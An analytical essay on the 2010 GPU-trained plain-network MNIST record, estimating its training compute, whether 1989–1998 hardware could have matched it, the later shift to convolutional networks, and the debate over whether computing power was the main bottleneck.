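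These networks failed to fit even their training data under ordinary descent, whereas the digit classifiers of 2006 had fitted theirs. A layer of six or 30 units also passes far less signal than one of 1,000 if the weights have the same range. Martens used special starting weights too, giving each unit only 15 non-zero incoming connections, so the success was not due to the descent method alone.

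By 2013, researchers could train such auto-encoders about as well with first-order descent if they chose the random starting weights carefully and increased the momentum gradually. Glorot et al., in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, made another simple change by replacing the curve with a function that outputs a unit's sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the slope is exactly 1 for every active unit. With large labelled datasets, these networks reached their best performance without pre-training. Cireşan and colleagues had used neither momentum nor the new units. On MNIST, wide tanh layers with suitably sized weights were apparently enough.

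### Depth was possible, but was it useful?

Cireşan and colleagues cite network 5 as an example of more layers helping, but its nine layers of 1,000 units misclassified 0.44% of the test digits, while the five larger, tapering layers of network 4 misclassified 0.35%. The difference is only nine digits, about one standard error, and network 4 has over a third more weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra layers helped or hurt.

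A fair test of depth would hold the number of weights, the images and the training time constant. A network with one hidden layer would need about 14,200 units to have 12.1 million weights. The 2010 team trained no networks with a single hidden layer. In their 2011 report, networks with a single layer of 800 units averaged an error of 0.69% on deformed digits, but they had only about 680,000 weights, half as many as the smallest network of 2010. Their higher error could be due to their smaller size as easily as to their lack of depth.

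The team also didn't report how far the weights of the lower layers had moved from their starting values. Some of the nine layers might have done little more than pass on a scrambled image, as Bengio and colleagues had suspected of their own networks in 2006. An error rate of 0.44% on new digits makes this unlikely for most of the layers, but the team could have settled the question by training the same network with its lower layers frozen at their random starting values.

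## Could the same network have been trained in 1989 or 1998?

A researcher in 1989 could have used the same starting weights as the 2010 team, but might not have had the computing power to train 12 million weights for thousands of epochs. How long that would have taken depends on how many arithmetic operations the 2010 run needed and how many per second older machines actually performed in this kind of work.

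### How much arithmetic the record took

For each image, the program does about six operations per weight. In the forward pass, it multiplies the weight by the output of the unit below and adds the product to a sum. Carrying the error signal down takes another multiplication and addition, and so does adjusting the weight. Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which means at least 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The full schedule of about 2,300 epochs comes to

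$$6 \times 12.1\times10^{6} \times 60{,}000 \times 2300 \approx 1.0\times10^{16}$$

This count ignores a few small things. The error signal doesn't have to pass back through the bottom layer of weights, which saves about 6%. The program also has to compute the S-shaped curve, but only for 7,500 hidden units. Deforming the images on an ordinary processor would have added about 1% to the training time.

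The usual rule is six operations per weight. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI training runs, counts two operations per connection for the forward pass and four for the rest in its guide *Estimation*.

A much lower figure for the 2010 run, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, also circulates. This is almost exactly the number of operations in 30 epochs, so it probably covers only the early training that brought the error below 1%. The notes by cybertronai assume about 800 epochs, which would give only 5.8 × 10¹⁴ weight updates, well short of the number the team reports.

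The 2010 run was large for its time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems and reports that training computation doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010. The trend line for that period ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The 2010 run used 30 to 50 times as much, a level the trend would have taken another nine or ten years to reach.

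### How fast earlier digit networks trained

The published training times of older digit networks are the better basis for estimating how long this network would have taken to train in 1989 or 1998. Manufacturers' peak speeds are less useful because real programs run well below them.

The 1989 network of Le Cun and colleagues had 98,442 connections. It needed about three days on a SPARCstation 1, a desktop workstation from Sun, to go through 9,840 images 30 times:

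$$\frac{6\times 98{,}442\times 9{,}840\times 30}{3\times 86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 0.67\ \text{million operations per second}$$

The total is 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, close to the 1.8 × 10¹¹ that Epoch AI lists for an AT&T digit recogniser from that month.

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5, which has 345,308 connections, for 20 passes through 60,000 images. That took 2.5 × 10¹² operations by this count, while Epoch AI lists 2.8 × 10¹². The training ran for two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor in a Silicon Graphics server, which works out to 10 to 14 million operations per second. (The 1998 paper gives this time for 10 to 20 passes. If it covers only ten, the rate was half as high.) The small repeat by cybertronai needed slightly more arithmetic than LeNet-5 and took 79 seconds on a laptop.

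At the 1989 rate, training LeNet-5 would have taken about six weeks. This is consistent with the recollection of LeCun and colleagues, who write that in 1989 a recogniser as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, and "was therefore not even considered". The 2010 run used 2,400 to 4,000 times as much arithmetic as training LeNet-5.

| Training run | Test error | Operations | Time at the 1989 rate | Time at the 1998 rate |
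|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.8% | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Plain network with 800 hidden units, 100 to 500 epochs | 0.7% | 2 × 10¹³ to 1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 to 5 years | 20 to 100 days |
| Network 4 of 2010, first 20 to 30 epochs | below 1% | 0.9 to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 to 6 years | 3 to 4 months |
| Network 1 of 2010, 2,300 epochs | 0.49% | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 52 years | 3 years |
| Network 4 of 2010, whole run | 0.35% | 0.6 to 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 280 to 470 years | 16 to 26 years |

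Network 4 would have taken almost two minutes per image at the 1989 rate and about six seconds at the 1998 rate, compared with three milliseconds on the graphics card.

### How much better code would have helped

These times are for the programs researchers actually used, and faster ones were possible. After training the 1989 network, Le Cun and colleagues moved it to a signal-processing chip with a peak speed of 12.5 million multiply-add steps per second, or 25 million operations per second. The chip classified more than 30 digits per second, which took about 6 million operations per second, a quarter of its peak. A training program that ran at that speed would have taken 32 to 54 years to train network 4. Even at the chip's peak speed, training would have taken 8 to 13 years.

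The 1998 processor could in principle do 400 million operations per second, and LeNet-5's training used about 3% of that. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which computes many short sums. A plain network computes long sums, which would probably have suited the processor better. With a program ten times as fast, the full run would have taken between one and a half and three years. Making it much shorter would have been hard because the weights don't fit in a processor's small, fast memory. To finish in one year, the machine would have had to move about 800 MB of data per second continuously.

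The 2010 paper allows a rough cross-check. Cireşan and colleagues write that processor cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested plain networks on MNIST. Training Network 4 would have taken about 190 days on their own processor, and so at least ten years on one of those older cores.

A researcher who started in 1998 could have finished in less than 16 years by moving the partly trained network to a faster computer whenever one came out. The team's processor in 2010 performed about 600 million operations per second, 50 times the 1998 rate. If speeds grew steadily between 1998 and 2010, the run would have ended after six or seven years, in 2004 or 2005.

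### A plain network that 1998 could have afforded

The 800-unit network of 2003 is a more interesting case, because its score of 0.7% equalled the best in the 1998 paper, that of the three combined LeNet-4 networks. Simard and colleagues trained it on 50,000 digits and multiplied the learning rate by 0.3 after every 100 epochs. They don't give the number of epochs beyond "hundreds". With 29 by 29 inputs the network has about 682,000 weights, so 100 epochs at the 1998 rate would have taken

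$$\frac{6\times 682{,}000\times 50{,}000\times 100}{12\times10^{6}\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.7\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 20\ \text{days}$$

and 500 epochs about 100 days. Deforming the digits would have added perhaps a tenth to a quarter, if one scales up the time that the 2010 team's processor needed for it.

That is a long run for 1998, but researchers had already done comparable ones. The 800-unit network needed between 2 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.8 × 10¹³ operations for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program IBM published in 1992, and 3.2 × 10¹³ for the LSTM of 1997, a recurrent network designed to avoid vanishing gradients.

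LeCun and colleagues also argued that training time is of little interest to the people who use the finished system, and that they would accept a great deal of it for a marginal gain in accuracy. By that standard, a few months of training on one processor would have been reasonable.

A plain network could have tied for the MNIST record in 1998 if someone had thought of elastic deformation, which doesn't require a fast computer. Affine changes alone would not have been enough, since they gave an error of 1.1%.

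This estimate covers only the time needed to repeat a method that somebody has already found. Finding it meant trying different strengths and degrees of smoothing, and a poor choice can lower accuracy by several tenths of a percentage point. Ten trials of 20 to 100 days each would have taken a 1998 processor between half a year and almost three years. Shorter trials with smaller networks would have helped, as would a server with many processors, each training a different network. Still, trial and error takes a long time on slow machines, which may be part of the reason nobody published the method before 2003.

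Some of the later gains were also nearly feasible. Network 1, the smallest of 2010, would have taken about three years to train at the 1998 rate, or three and a half months with code ten times as fast. Its error of 0.49% would have been a clear record. Reaching 0.35% required nine times as many weights.

### Could a supercomputer have done it?

The fastest machines of the early 1990s far outperformed any workstation. To complete the full run in a year, a computer has to sustain 190 to 320 million operations per second. A Cray Y-MP, Cray's top model from 1988, had up to eight processors, each with a peak of about 330 million operations per second. All eight, at half their peak, would have finished network 4 in about two to three months. The Connection Machine CM-5 of 1991 instead combined hundreds of much slower processors. In 1993, one with 1,024 processors at the Los Alamos laboratory reached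 about 60 billion operations per second on a standard test, solving a very large system of linear equations. At that speed, the 2010 run would have taken one or two days.

It would not have run at that speed, because online training is hard to divide among many processors. If a thousand processors each took a different image, they would all have to work out their error signals from the same weights, and the program could adjust the weights only once per thousand images. The 138 million images of the full run would give 138,000 adjustments instead of 138 million. Averaging over similar digits improves each adjustment only a little, so the network would probably have needed far more epochs. Small batches do less harm, and Glorot and Bengio trained deep networks on batches of ten, but a batch of ten can use only ten processors.

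Alternatively, the program can split the network and give each processor some of the units in every layer. This leaves the online method intact. But a unit needs all the outputs of the layer below to complete its sum, so the processors must exchange results after each layer, both on the way up and on the way down. For network 4, this makes about 11 exchanges per image and 1.5 billion over the whole run.

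How much these exchanges matter depends on the speed the cluster has to match. To match the graphics card of Cireşan and colleagues, a cluster would have had to complete each exchange in less than 0.3 milliseconds, even if its arithmetic had taken no time. Someone using a CM-5 would not have been competing with such a card. If each of the 1.5 billion exchanges had taken a full millisecond, together they would have taken about 18 days, and the whole run around three weeks. Delays mattered less on the Cray because its eight processors shared one memory.

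The full run was therefore probably possible by about 1992, and would have taken between three weeks and three months for anyone with sole use of one of the world's largest computers. Large versions of these machines cost more than $10 million. If a $10 million machine lasts five years, two months of its time are worth about $330,000, before electricity and staff. Training all five of the 2010 designs would have cost almost $900,000. The team's graphics card cost a few hundred dollars. Nobody in 1992 had a good reason to expect such a network to work, given the widespread view that large plain networks generalise badly and that deep ones don't train.

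Epoch AI estimates that a language model the University of Montréal published in November 2000 took 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations to train, slightly more than the lower figure for network 4. The researchers had plenty of text to train it on. Such estimates are rough, and Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three either way even in its most confident entries. Still, an academic laboratory that cared enough about a problem could have used about as much computing in 2000 as the 2010 record took.

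### Memory and data in 1989

In 1989 memory capacity was an obstacle as well as speed. Network 4 needs 48 MB for its weights, while a SPARCstation 1 could hold at most 64 MB, and most had much less. LeCun and colleagues include memory requirements among their objections to plain networks, whose many weights could rule out some kinds of hardware. Memory speed, however, hardly mattered yet, because with two minutes of arithmetic per image, the machine would have had to move less than 2 MB per second.

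The shortage of data was more serious. MNIST, with its 60,000 training digits, would not exist for another five years. Le Cun and colleagues trained on 7,291 handwritten digits, taken from postcodes on mail passing through the Buffalo post office, and 2,549 printed ones. They could have deformed these to make more, but supplying 138 million images would have taken about 19,000 variants of each handwritten digit, compared with 2,300 in 2010. Deformed copies also cannot replace digits from more writers. After training LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, LeCun and colleagues concluded that even a specialised network would benefit from more real examples. The 2010 team did not try a smaller collection, so it is unknown how much worse their network would have done with 7,291 digits.

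Researchers in 1989 also could not have measured the result properly, because their test set had only 2,007 handwritten digits. An error rate of 0.35% on that set is seven mistakes, and 0.7% is fourteen. That difference is only one and a half standard errors, so even a halving of the error could have been luck. Le Cun and colleagues also traced about half of their network's mistakes on the test set to digits that an earlier program had cut out of the postcode badly, and another quarter to wrong labels. No amount of training is likely to have brought the error on those images close to 0.35%.

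## What happened to plain networks after 2010?

The IDSIA team set one more MNIST record with plain networks and then switched to convolutional ones. It kept most of its method: weight updates by backpropagation after every image, continually deformed digits, small random starting weights and the same S-shaped activation function. Its later records therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of the two designs.

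### A committee of seven plain networks

In March 2011 Cireşan and colleagues lowered the error rate to 0.31% with a committee. Seven networks of the 2010 record design each read the digit, and the program averages their outputs:

$$\bar{y}_k = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} y_k^{(m)}$$

If one member scores 9 slightly higher than the correct 4, the other six can outvote it. This works only if the members misread different digits, but networks trained on the same images tend to misread the same digits.

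The team made the members differ by changing the width of the digits. MNIST's makers kept each digit's proportions when they scaled it, so the width varies with the handwriting. Before training, the program stretched or squeezed every digit except the 1s to a uniform width, which was 10 pixels for the first network, 12 for the second and so on up to 20 for the sixth. The seventh member was the 2010 record network, trained on the original digits. The program also had to rescale the test digits, and the team doesn't explain how it recognised the 1s among them without using the labels. Their narrowness would probably have been enough.

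The members' error rates ranged from 0.35% to 0.52%, with a mean of 0.43%. The committee made 31 errors, four fewer than its best member, but this gap is again too small to prove anything. The team's trials with small networks of 800 hidden units, all trained on deformed digits, provide better evidence that different widths help.

| How the seven members differed | Mean error of the members | Error of the committee | Reduction |
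|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.69% | 0.56% | 19% |
| Choice of training and validation digits | 0.73% | 0.53% | 27% |
| Settings of the deformation | 0.74% | 0.49% | 33% |
| Width of the digits | 0.67% | 0.43% | 36% |

The last committee did about as well as a single deep network of similar size. Its seven networks have one hidden layer each and about 4.8 million weights in total. In 2010, a network with three hidden layers and 3.3 million weights had an error rate of 0.46%, and one with four hidden layers and 6.7 million weights had an error rate of 0.41%.

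### Convolutional networks on graphics cards

A few months later the team presented convolutional networks for graphics cards at IJCAI, a large AI conference. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and the outputs of each filter form a map. Between these layers the team put max-pooling layers, which divide each map into small squares and keep only the largest output in each. This shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a stroke matter less.

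The best of these networks for MNIST had six convolutional layers, with 20 maps in the first and 120 in the last, and a fully connected layer of 150 units on top. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues report an error rate of 0.35%, the same as the plain network's. But the convolutional network learned faster, getting below 1% error after three epochs, while the plain networks had needed 20 to 30.

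They also tried two collections of pictures that are harder than digits. On one of them, NORB, which contains stereo images of objects, the average error was 2.53%, against a previous best of 2.87%. Deforming the images seemed to make the results worse, probably because bending a flat picture is a poor imitation of turning a solid object. Adding fixed, hand-designed contrast filters in front of the network lowered the error from 4.71% to 2.53%, so built-in knowledge still helped. The graphics card's speed was essential here, because one epoch took 35 minutes on the card and more than 35 hours on a processor, even with compiler-optimised code.

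CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The convolutional network reached an error of 19.51%, down from the previous best of 20.40%. As with the digits, altering the training images brought a large gain for little extra computing. Randomly shifting them by up to 5% cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3% and made each epoch only a fifth longer. Tripling the number of maps then made each epoch almost five times as long and cut the error by less than one further percentage point.

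A committee of convolutional networks lowered the MNIST record to 0.27% later in 2011, and a larger committee lowered it to 0.23% the next year. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) describe the larger one in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They trained 35 networks, which they call columns, with five for each of the six digit widths and five for the original digits. Each column was quite small, with two convolutional layers of 20 and 40 maps, and the columns individually averaged 0.44% error.

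Using different widths again mattered. A committee of five columns trained on the original digits had an error rate of 0.46%, hardly better than the columns' average of 0.47%. The team also trained a single column on all seven versions of the digits, which had an error rate of 0.52%. The gain therefore came from averaging networks that make different mistakes, not from the additional images.

The same approach worked on other tasks. For German traffic signs, the team trained 25 columns on photographs with five different treatments of brightness and contrast. The committee misclassified 0.54% of 12,569 test images, half the human error rate and a third of the next best method's. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards. On CIFAR-10, a committee of eight networks cut the error to 11.21%.

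In autumn 2012, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition for recognising photographs. It was a much larger convolutional network that Hinton's group had trained on two graphics cards. Convolutional networks soon became the standard method.

### What convolution saved

The team trained both designs on the same seven versions of MNIST, so the scores can be compared version by version. Each plain score comes from one network, and each convolutional score is the mean of five.

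| Width of the digits (pixels) | Plain network, 12.1 million weights | Convolutional network, 76,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| 12 | 0.45% | 0.44% |
| 14 | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 16 | 0.49% | 0.40% |
| 18 | 0.36% | 0.40% |
| 20 | 0.38% | 0.39% |
| Original digits | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Mean | 0.43% | 0.44% |

The two designs were equally accurate on average. The table also suggests that the record error rate of 0.35% came from a lucky run. The plain design averaged 0.42% over the widths from 12 to 20 pixels, and those widths did not make the digits harder for the convolutional networks. The record design's typical error rate might therefore be about 0.4%.

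The costs were very different. The count of 76,000 weights follows from the published layer sizes, if every map in the second convolutional layer reads all 20 maps below it:

$$20\cdot17 + 40\cdot501 + 150\cdot361 + 10\cdot151 = 76{,}040$$

The network applies each filter at many positions, so it uses an average weight about 25 times per image. That makes 1.9 million multiply-add steps in the forward pass, compared with 12.1 million for the plain network. It also trained for about 800 epochs instead of some 2,300. Using the rule of six operations for every multiply-add step in the forward pass, the training comes to

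$$6 \times 1.9\times10^{6}\times 60{,}000\times 800 \approx 5.5\times10^{14}$$

operations, about an eighteenth of the 10¹⁶ that the plain network needed. All 35 columns together took roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations and made 23 errors. The seven plain networks took about 7 × 10¹⁶, if each ran the full schedule, and made 31.

The saving in training time was smaller. A column trained in almost 14 hours, while the plain record network took 114.5 hours on an older card, from 2008. The team's newer card adjusted the weights of plain networks about one and a half times as fast. Large plain layers use a graphics card more fully than small convolutional ones, which makes up for part of their extra arithmetic.

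Training a single column at LeNet-5's 1998 speed would have taken about a year and a half, compared with about 26 years for the plain record network's full schedule.

### What the switch means

Convolution was at least as old as backpropagation. Kunihiko Fukushima published the Neocognitron, a layered network with local detectors that repeat across the image, in 1980, and the group at Bell Laboratories trained its convolutional network by backpropagation in 1989. The switch to convolutional networks therefore replaced one old method with another, and both set records on graphics cards. This fits the view that the older methods had been held back by slow machines.

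It also answers the objection that a fair comparison would give the plain network's rivals the same hardware. On MNIST, a single convolutional network hardly benefited from a graphics card. Simard and colleagues had reached 0.40% error on an ordinary processor in 2003, and eight years later the best single convolutional network on a graphics card reached 0.35%. Plain networks went from 0.70% to 0.35% in about the same time. Part of the reason may be that mislabeled and illegible digits in the test set left little room for improvement below 0.35%. But on this benchmark, much more computing evidently made up for the structure that the plain network lacks.

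The plain network was still an inefficient use of computing, since a convolutional network reached the same accuracy with far less. Hinton and colleagues name two facts about pictures that convolution exploits. Nearby pixels depend on one another more than distant ones do, so small neighbourhoods hold useful clues, and the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere in the image.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much weight sharing speeds up learning in a simplified model. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and two student networks learn to reproduce those labels. Both students process small neighbourhoods, but one uses the same weights at all *P* positions and the other has separate weights for each. If the contents of the positions are independent, the student with shared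 weights learns exactly *P* times as fast, because its one filter learns from every position in each input.

In real pictures, neighbouring positions resemble one another, and the advantage of shared weights can shrink. With correlated positions and well-chosen learning rates, the student with separate weights had the lower error early in training, though the student with shared weights overtook it later. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) argues that local connections are the essential ingredient, even without shared weights. In a small experiment in *Building on Efficient Foundations* (2024), replacing the first layer of a plain network with one that groups neighbouring pixels improved its score on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with that view.

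In principle, a plain network can do anything a convolutional one can. Lin, Memisevic and Konda pointed out in 2015 that a trained convolutional network can be converted into a plain one by copying its filters to every position and setting all the other weights to zero. Getting backpropagation to find such weights is difficult.

### Plain networks on photographs

MNIST is unusually easy for plain networks because its makers scaled and centred every digit. Photographs are much harder. To find the limits of plain networks, Lin, Memisevic and Konda trained them on the photographs in CIFAR-10 in *How far can we go without convolution* (2015).

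"How Far Can We Go without Convolution" (2015) reports tests of plain networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Most hidden units output zero for any given image and then passed back no error signal. To keep the signal flowing, the researchers put linear layers of 1,000 units between the layers of 4,000. They also pre-trained the networks layer by layer as auto-encoders. Their best network without altered images had an error of 30.4%. A smaller one trained with flipped, rotated and shifted images reached 21.4%, which they put at about ten percentage points behind a well-trained convolutional network. The 2010 team had needed no unsupervised pre-training for digits, but in 2015 it was still part of the best method for plain networks on photographs.

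Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, helped plain networks in a different way, called distillation. They first trained a committee of 16 convolutional networks, which had an error of 6.2%. A student network then learned to reproduce the committee's ten output scores for each image. These scores carry more information than a label alone, for example that a certain truck looks a little like a car. An automatic search chose the learning rate, layer widths and other settings for each kind of student, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain a student's weak results.

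The best plain student, with 31.6 million weights, had an error of 25.7%. With the same number of weights, a student with one convolutional layer had an error of 12.3%, and one with four had 7.4%. Even a student with one convolutional layer and only a million weights did much better than any plain one, at 15.5%. The best plain student had two hidden layers, and more depth made the plain students worse, with an error of 28.5% at five layers. Tripling the number of weights from 10 million to 31.6 million lowered the best plain design's error by less than one percentage point.

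Urban and colleagues concluded that convolution is critical for this task, and thought it very unlikely that a shallow plain network with up to 100 million weights could ever catch up. But a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image, so comparing networks with equal numbers of weights gave the convolutional students more arithmetic. *Fully-Connected Neural Nets*, an annotated reading list on gwern.net, describes the negative result on scaling as "wrong, but why?"

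### Twelve million photographs

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained networks at the scale that earlier work had lacked. Like the plain networks of 2010, theirs take in the whole image as one long list of numbers, but they also use newer normalisation steps and skip connections. The normalisation steps keep the sizes of the outputs steady. The skip connections add each block's input to its output, which gives the error signal a direct path back to earlier layers.

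The first experiments used only CIFAR-10. A plain network trained for 5,000 epochs on randomly altered photographs had an error of 24.6%, compared with 6.8% for the convolutional ResNet-18. The plain network saw 250 million images during training, more than the 138 million used for the 2010 record. Training on an endless supply of altered copies had brought plain networks level with convolutional ones on digits, but on photographs the plain network still made more than three times as many errors.

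New photographs helped far more. Bachmann and colleagues first trained a network of 124 million weights on about 12 million labeled photographs in some 11,000 categories, then adapted it to each test collection. On CIFAR-10 the error fell to 5.8%, and to 4.5% when the network averaged its answers over 100 differently cropped copies of each test image.

| System | Training images | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ImageNet |
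|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, altered | 21.4% | |
| Plain student, Urban and colleagues | CIFAR-10, altered, with the committee's scores | 25.7% | |
| Student with four convolutional layers, Urban and colleagues | The same | 7.4% | |
| Plain network, Bachmann and colleagues | Only the collection it was tested on, altered | 24.6% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-18, Bachmann and colleagues | Only the collection it was tested on, altered | 6.8% | 30.3% |
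| Plain network, Bachmann and colleagues | 12 million other photographs first, altered | 5.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops | The same | 4.5% | 48.5% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the plain network remained far behind ResNet-18, even though only the plain network had the benefit of the 12 million photographs. Part of the gap may be due to resolution, because the plain network used images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and ResNet-18 used the originals. Position also matters, because objects in ImageNet are often off-centre. Averaging over crops improved the result by eight points on ImageNet but by little more than one on CIFAR-10.

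Even with 12 million training photographs, plain networks still needed random alterations to do well. A network with 74 million weights had an error of 30.1% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the unaltered photographs, worse than the network trained only on altered CIFAR-10 images. With alterations, its error fell to 8.5%. Many units in its first layer also came to respond to small regions of the picture, rather like the filters of a convolutional network, whereas the weights stayed mostly unstructured without alterations.

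This took surprisingly little hardware. One epoch on the 12 million photographs lasted about 450 seconds on a single graphics card, so 800 epochs took

$$800 \times 450\ \text{s} = 360{,}000\ \text{s} = 100\ \text{hours}$$

which is slightly less than the 114.5 hours of the 2010 record. In that time the card did about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 700 times as many as in 2010. Large batches made this possible. Cireşan and colleagues had insisted on adjusting the weights after every image, but Bachmann and colleagues adjusted them once per 16,384 images and found that large batches gave plain networks better results, the opposite of the usual experience with convolutional ones.

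A plain network also takes little computation to run. One with 67 million weights needs about 67 million steps per image, while ResNet-152, a convolutional network of similar size, needs 13 billion by the same count. The main drawback of the plain network's lack of structure is that it needs more training images.

Bachmann and colleagues measured how the error *E* falls as the training computation *C* grows, and fitted the curve

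$$E(C) = a\,(b + C)^{-\alpha} + E_\infty$$

where *E*∞ is the error that no amount of computing removes. For CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, *α* was about 0.25. Once *C* is large, halving the removable part of the error therefore takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing. The best way to spend it is mostly on more images. With a hundred times the computing, a plain network should have about five times as many weights and train on about 20 times as many different images. For transformers, the networks behind language models, the usual advice is to increase both tenfold.

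### Dense layers today

No plain network seems to have beaten these ImageNet scores since 2023. Newer designs with "MLP" in their names usually divide the image into patches and apply the same small network to each, which brings back much of convolution's structure. One such design, *evMLP* (2025), had an error of 26.5% on ImageNet without extra data. Plain networks still do badly on small collections of images. In *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (2025), a plain network with 99 million weights judged from the pixels whether a photograph was private. It was about ten percentage points less accurate than a network with fewer than 2,000 weights that used features already extracted from the photograph.

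Depth is much less of an obstacle than it was. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) describes networks of about a thousand layers that learn to reach goals by trial and error, helped by skip connections and normalisation.

The fully connected, or dense, layers that make up plain networks now account for most of the computation in large general-purpose models, according to *Compute Better Spent* by Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024). Qiu and colleagues looked for sparser or more regular replacements, citing convolution as a successful example, and found one that matched a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet with 3.8 times less computation. A follow-up, *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices* (2024), compared many such structures by how fast performance improves with training computation. None scaled noticeably better than dense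 layers, but the paper proposed a more efficient alternative based on what the best structures had in common.

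## Does the result show that 1980s algorithms mainly lacked computing power?

Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. They concluded from their record that this progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", and added in brackets that the future would belong to methods combining the best of both.

Their growth figure roughly fits the training times of digit networks. The 2010 graphics card performed about 24 billion operations per second, 36,000 times the rate of the 1989 workstation. Speed therefore grew by a factor of about 150 per decade, without adjusting for the card's lower price.

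To get from the record to the compute-bottleneck thesis, one needs four premises:

1. The learning algorithm dates from the 1980s or earlier.
2. The computing power was new.
3. The old algorithm, with the new computing power, did far better than before.
4. Nothing else that mattered had changed.

If all four premises hold, a lack of computing power had held the algorithm back. The computing power was certainly new, and the improvement was real compared with earlier plain networks, whose best error rate was 0.70%. But Cireşan and colleagues never claim that nothing else had changed. Without that premise, the record shows only that computing power was one of the things missing, not that it was the main one.

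### How old were the ingredients?

| Ingredient | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 as a general method, 1974 to 1986 for neural networks | Algorithm |
| Scaled tanh curve | 1998 at the latest | Algorithm |
| MNIST | 1994 | Data |
| Fresh affine deformations during training | 1996 at the latest | Data, made by a program |
| Elastic deformation | 2003 | Data, made by a program |
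| CUDA | 2007 | Software for using the hardware |
| GTX 280 graphics card | 2008 | Computing |
| Starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05 | Chosen for the 2010 networks, but possible at any time | Training practice |

Backpropagation is old enough. Schmidhuber dates the general method to 1970 and credits it to the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa. The curve may be older than its date in the table. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who rebuilt a digit network from 1989, suspects that the original already used a version of it.

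Elastic deformation is harder to classify. It produces data, but it is a short program that somebody had to think of. Cireşan and colleagues contrast hardware with algorithms and software, and in that division it belongs with the software. Deformed images account for between a fifth and three quarters of the gain, depending on the method of counting, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how deformation is classified.

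Some of the speed also came from software, since CUDA made graphics cards much easier to program than they had been in 2005. Even with CUDA, Schmidhuber writes, succeeding with the team's convolutional networks required a precise understanding of how graphics cards work internally.

The result supports a narrower claim, that extra computing power best explains why plain networks improved between 2003 and 2010. Simard and colleagues already had backpropagation, MNIST and elastic deformation in 2003, and the error of plain networks then halved by 2010, mainly through larger networks and longer training. In the 1980s, MNIST and elastic deformation were also missing, so a lack of computing power is one of several explanations for the algorithms' limited results.

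### The case for computing power

Schmidhuber has defended the stronger version for years. He argues that the only really important task in building the convolutional networks of 2011 and 2012 was to speed up known training techniques with graphics cards. He grants that newer ideas such as dropout helped, but says nobody needed them to win image recognition contests.

In a lecture for the website Serious Science, he argues that slow hardware also held back backpropagation in earlier decades. Computers of the 1980s were about 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s, when researchers were developing the ideas behind backpropagation. That made them fast enough for the first experiments on desktop machines. In his account, deep networks became practical only in 2010, when graphics cards became fast enough to train networks that had "seemed untrainable before".

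The lecture also repeats the anonymous reviewer's "wake-up call" remark, for which Schmidhuber is the only source. In the lecture, the remark follows the claim that graphics cards had finally become fast enough. In his essay on the laboratory's history, it follows the claim that deep networks can do without unsupervised pre-training. That is a separate question from whether computing power had been the main obstacle. The nine-layer network is also weaker evidence that speed mattered than the lecture suggests, because its starting weights happened to suit its wide layers, and a slow machine could have used the same weights just as well.

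Schmidhuber has a stake in the question. If speed was decisive, most of the credit goes to the people who invented the methods decades earlier and to the teams that first made them fast, including his own, and less goes to Hinton's group for its new techniques. He also disputes that these techniques were new, tracing dropout to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson and the units that output zero for negative sums to Fukushima in 1969. He published a critique of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which went to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, and followed it with a longer report in 2022. He may still be right about hardware, but his stake is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

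A founder of Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, recalls in a Web of Stories interview that people did use the machine for neural networks, but that it was thousands of times too slow to make them really work. This seems too pessimistic for digit recognition, at least for the 1991 model, which could probably have finished the whole 2010 training run in about three weeks. He may have had earlier versions of the machine or harder tasks in mind.

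The best-known general argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Sutton argues that general methods that use computation have worked best in the end, by a large margin. He writes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first but later holds the programs back, and that the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

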